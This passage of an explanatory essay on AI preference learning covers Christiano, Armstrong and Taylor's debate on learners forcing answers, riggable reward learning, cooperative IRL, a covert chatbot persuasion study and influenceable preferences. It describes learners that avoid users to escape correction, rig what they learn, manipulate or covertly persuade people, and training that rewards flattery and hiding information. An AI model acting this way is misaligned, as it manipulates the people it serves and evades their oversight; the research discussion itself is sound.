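$u$ is an answer the user might give and $a$ is a delivery the robot might make. The same robot would now accept a detour with a penalty of up to 0.4 to *reach* the restaurant.

The observation model gives the probability of each answer, so whether the robot asks depends on how reliable it assumes people are. If users name the right place 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.2. If they do so only 60% of the time, no answer would change the robot's plan, so asking is worth nothing.

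Christiano's other remedy is for the robot to learn preferences about the process as well as the outcome. Users would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should avoid them so that they can't correct it, and the robot can learn this just as it learns where to deliver things. Christiano points out that the robot is then learning something more like robust instructions than human values, since nobody has a fundamental interest in how a robot makes decisions. He considers this approach less principled, but easier to use when a robot can't calculate all the probabilities. The robot must still predict the answer to a hypothetical question, although this particular answer is easy to guess.

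### Could a learner force the answer it wants?

A robot with an incentive to ask the user a question may also have an incentive to get a particular answer. In the comments on his 2016 post about IRL, Armstrong added an energy penalty for going to the office. Suppose the designers define "the user wants home delivery" as "the user says 'home' if asked", and the trip to the office reduces the reward by 0.3. Asking honestly is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is less than the 1 the robot gets by forcing the user to say "home".

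Christiano replied that the problem is the definition. In the usual Bayesian model, the user's preference exists before the robot does anything, and the user's words are an effect of it, so forcing someone to say "home" doesn't change what they want. The robot also can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction. If its belief in home starts at 0.60 and the user's answers are 80% reliable, it expects to hear "home" with probability 0.56, which would raise that belief to 0.86, and "office" with probability 0.44, which would lower it to 0.27. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is still 0.60.

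Christiano argued that even a badly wrong model of speech wouldn't lead to manipulation. If the robot doesn't model how its actions affect what people say, it has no reason to act differently to change their answers. If it does model this, it will discount the answers it has forced. He could not construct a Bayesian agent in between, which would try to change people's answers without discounting them. He allowed for exceptions when designers write the rule for learning from speech by hand, without a model of where the words come from, or let the preferences themselves depend on what the robot does.

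Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gave a numerical example. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and no dose is worth 0. Afterwards the person says whether they like heroin, and the AI assumes that the answer is right 80% of the time whether or not they had a dose. Giving the dose has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the AI doesn't give it. Asking without giving a dose is worth about 1, because the AI expects a "yes" 44% of the time, which would raise its belief to 73% and make a later dose worth 2.27.

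The AI in this example predicts people badly, though. Someone who has just had heroin may well say they want it, whatever they wanted before. Taylor wondered whether Armstrong had in mind an AI with two models, an accurate one for predicting what people will say and a naive one for interpreting it. If that AI is certain that a person given heroin will say "yes", and that it will then treat the "yes" as 80% reliable, it values the dose at 2.27 instead of −1 and gives it. Taylor called this design weird and knew of nobody who had recommended it for learning human values.

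Armstrong answered that he meant an AI that assumes people are fully rational. It correctly predicts that they will take more heroin if somebody forces it on them and not otherwise. A reward function in which people like heroin *if it has been forced on them* makes both actions rational. Similarly, if someone at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, a sensible model infers that they are lying, whereas a model that assumes full rationality infers that they enjoy being threatened.

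Armstrong's AI can give people heroin without biasing its own learning. It can treat preferences as fixed in advance, as Christiano requires, and still conclude that people like heroin. It needn't reach this conclusion, because the two predictions don't show how people compare forced heroin with no heroin. If a person fights off the needle, and the AI counts this as a choice and assumes they are fully rational, it should infer that they would rather not be forced. But if they never had a chance to resist, their behaviour is consistent with a high reward for forced heroin.

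Christiano and Taylor were therefore right that a standard Bayesian learner has no incentive to force an answer, but Armstrong was right that it can still draw a terrible conclusion from a forced one. To avoid that, the learner needs an observation model of speech that includes what it did to the speaker beforehand. The model also needs a normative assumption that words spoken at gunpoint or after a forced dose are poor evidence of what someone values.

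### Learning processes that a learner can rig

Armstrong later formalised the argument with researchers at DeepMind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the reward function it will learn on average. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the learner can't change, which is the condition Christiano had in mind.

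In their main example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. A child who has learned to want to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who has learned to want to be a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. It would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because 9 is more than 1.

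Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither of them. Without an answer, it gave each career half weight, so going straight for the banker's money had an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by what the parents would have said, the agent earned −0.1, while an agent that went for the doctor's stethoscope earned 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the same avoidance as in Christiano's delivery robot.

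Keeping the average fixed is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average hasn't changed, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

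As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people *would have said* if the learner had followed some default behaviour, such as never having been switched on. The learner can still influence what people say, but this gives it no information about what they would otherwise have said. This works in the grid, where the default is to ask the mother. Outside the grid, the learner would have to estimate an answer that nobody gave, and somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

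Many of the chatbots in the section on ordinary conversation fall under Christiano's first exception, because their designers specified how to train on a message without modelling where it came from. Taylor's weird design also looks closer to practice than it did in 2016. When reinforcement learning trains a chatbot on live conversations, real people respond to it and a fixed rule turns their responses into a score. The chatbot can learn to influence people by trial and error, even if it never represents that influence explicitly. Whether it does depends on how the developers train it and what they reward.

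### People who know that the learner is watching

People also choose their words and actions to influence the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a preference θ that only the human knows. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so teaching and learning don't have to be added as separate goals.

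In their example, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two of either or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better:

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
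|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Someone working alone would do best to make two staples, and standard IRL assumes that people act this way. But making two staples would lead the robot to infer, wrongly, that the person cares much more about staples than paperclips. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's. When both use their best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

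Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people teaching a robot to navigate under 500 different reward functions. The robot learned better rewards from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that followed the most rewarding paths. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that solving such games exactly still takes too long for a robot to do while it is working, although *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version.

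Like the rational speech acts model, cooperative IRL includes what the speaker believes about the listener. A robot that gets these beliefs wrong can learn less than one that ignores them. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a person walks along a pavement beside some grass, and a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just walking uses the grass half the time, while a person who is teaching the robot always uses it to show this. The robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that grass is allowed, then sees the person stay on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, its belief falls to 0.33. If it assumes that the person is teaching, its belief falls to 0. When grass is allowed and the person isn't teaching, a robot that assumes teaching will become certain half the time that grass is forbidden.

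Milli and Dragan warn against assuming that everyone is teaching, based on a proof that covers any game where both sides share the same payoff. A robot that takes people literally does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because teachers choose their behaviour to help that robot. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it correctly assumes that the person isn't teaching.

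Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their demonstration. Even with these participants, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70% of these participants fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a non-teacher. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching still identified the right reward function 90% of the time, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

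Improving the model's predictions may not fix this. In a small example by Milli and Dragan, one model gives nine observations four times the probability that another does, but gives the true preferences behind them a lower joint probability (0.125 compared with 0.148). A designer who chooses an observation model of speech by how well it predicts sentences may therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring preferences.

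Milli and Dragan's experiment used demonstrations. Speech can't be literal in quite the same way, because under the standard model a sentence carries no information if the speaker expects nobody to act on it. But their proof also applies when both candidate models include a listener and one adds a step of reasoning about that listener. For speech, the proof supports assuming the simpler speaker model when the designer is unsure.

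### Opinions that move

Cooperative IRL keeps θ fixed throughout the game, but real opinions can change during a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study that gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began covertly arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

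The open conversation shifted support for a payment of \$1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. On a scale combining three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant. The covert argument had less effect partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. People who did hear the argument still moved much less than people who had the open conversation.

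These results are reassuring about chatbots that slip arguments into other conversations, at least at the low dose tested. They are less reassuring about a learner that asks about a preference directly, because asking starts the kind of focused conversation in which people are easiest to persuade. However, Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift immediately afterwards, so we don't know how much of it would have lasted. In a separate test about social media, a smaller effect had fallen by about 40% after three weeks.

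An observation model can allow for persuasion if it includes what the learner said before the person answered. Suppose half of a group supports a policy, and that 90% of supporters and 10% of opponents normally say "yes" when asked. After a chatbot argues for the policy, 92% of supporters and 50% of opponents say "yes", an overall rise of 21 points. A learner that accounts for the conversation raises its belief that someone is a supporter from 0.50 to 0.65 on hearing "yes". A learner that ignores the conversation raises it to 0.90. Across the group, the second learner's average belief rises to 0.67, although by assumption nobody's preference has changed.

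That assumption may be wrong. People may have learned something true about the policy from the argument, in which case their later answers are better evidence of what they want. Or the argument may have changed what they want, so that their earlier and later answers were both correct when they gave them. The size of the shift doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Whose preferences count if they change?

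If preferences really do change, a learner needs to know which ones to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them after some exposure. The first exposure is worth −100 to the user, and each later one 100. A system that adds up the user's satisfaction at each moment will turn them into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

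Using only the user's initial preferences protects this user, but would also keep an existing conspiracy theorist from ever changing their mind. Using only the final preferences gives the system even more freedom to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on people's retrospective comparisons of chatbot replies partly fits this description, and such training can reward flattery and hiding information. They also consider a cautious rule under which the system acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to have. In the conspiracy example, the system would do nothing under this rule.

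Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives, and each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Their survey of plausible options doesn't prove that no good one exists. But they also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, such as teaching piano to a child who hates practice at first and later loves it. A learner can't distinguish this kind of influence from propaganda using the numbers alone.

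*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have changed under a baseline such as a human tutor. This would rule out the most drastic changes without anyone having to classify each one as good or bad. But enforcing the limit requires measuring the person's preferences from answers that the system's own conversations may have affected.

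### Preferences that form during the task

Sometimes a person has no earlier preference to protect. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film viewer who is still finding out which films they like, so their choices are partly experiments. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, includes "triggered" preferences, which people form only when the assistant shows them something. For example, someone buying running shoes may not know that carbon-fibre plates exist until the assistant mentions a pair that has them.

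On the shopping tasks, five language models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.09 and 0.30 for satisfying triggered preferences, where 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.71 and 0.84 for fixed requirements that the user had not mentioned. Prompting them to consider what they didn't know about the user made no consistent difference. The low scores are rough because the 100 shopping scenarios contained only about 35 triggered preferences in total. The models did better at booking travel.

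A language model also simulated the users in these tests. Its instructions already listed the triggered preferences and told it to reveal each one only if the assistant mentioned the relevant feature. *ACCORD* therefore tests whether assistants show people the right things, but it gives no evidence about how real people form preferences.

An observation model for such preferences has to include what the person has seen. Asking "Do you want anything else?" won't reveal whether shoppers would like carbon-fibre plates, because those who have never heard of them will say no either way. The assistant has to show a pair with plates and listen to the reaction, but showing the pair also helps create the preference. A limit on influence that counted every new preference would stop the assistant from mentioning the plates, but if the limit exempted information, the assistant could steer the shopper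 by choosing which shoes to show.
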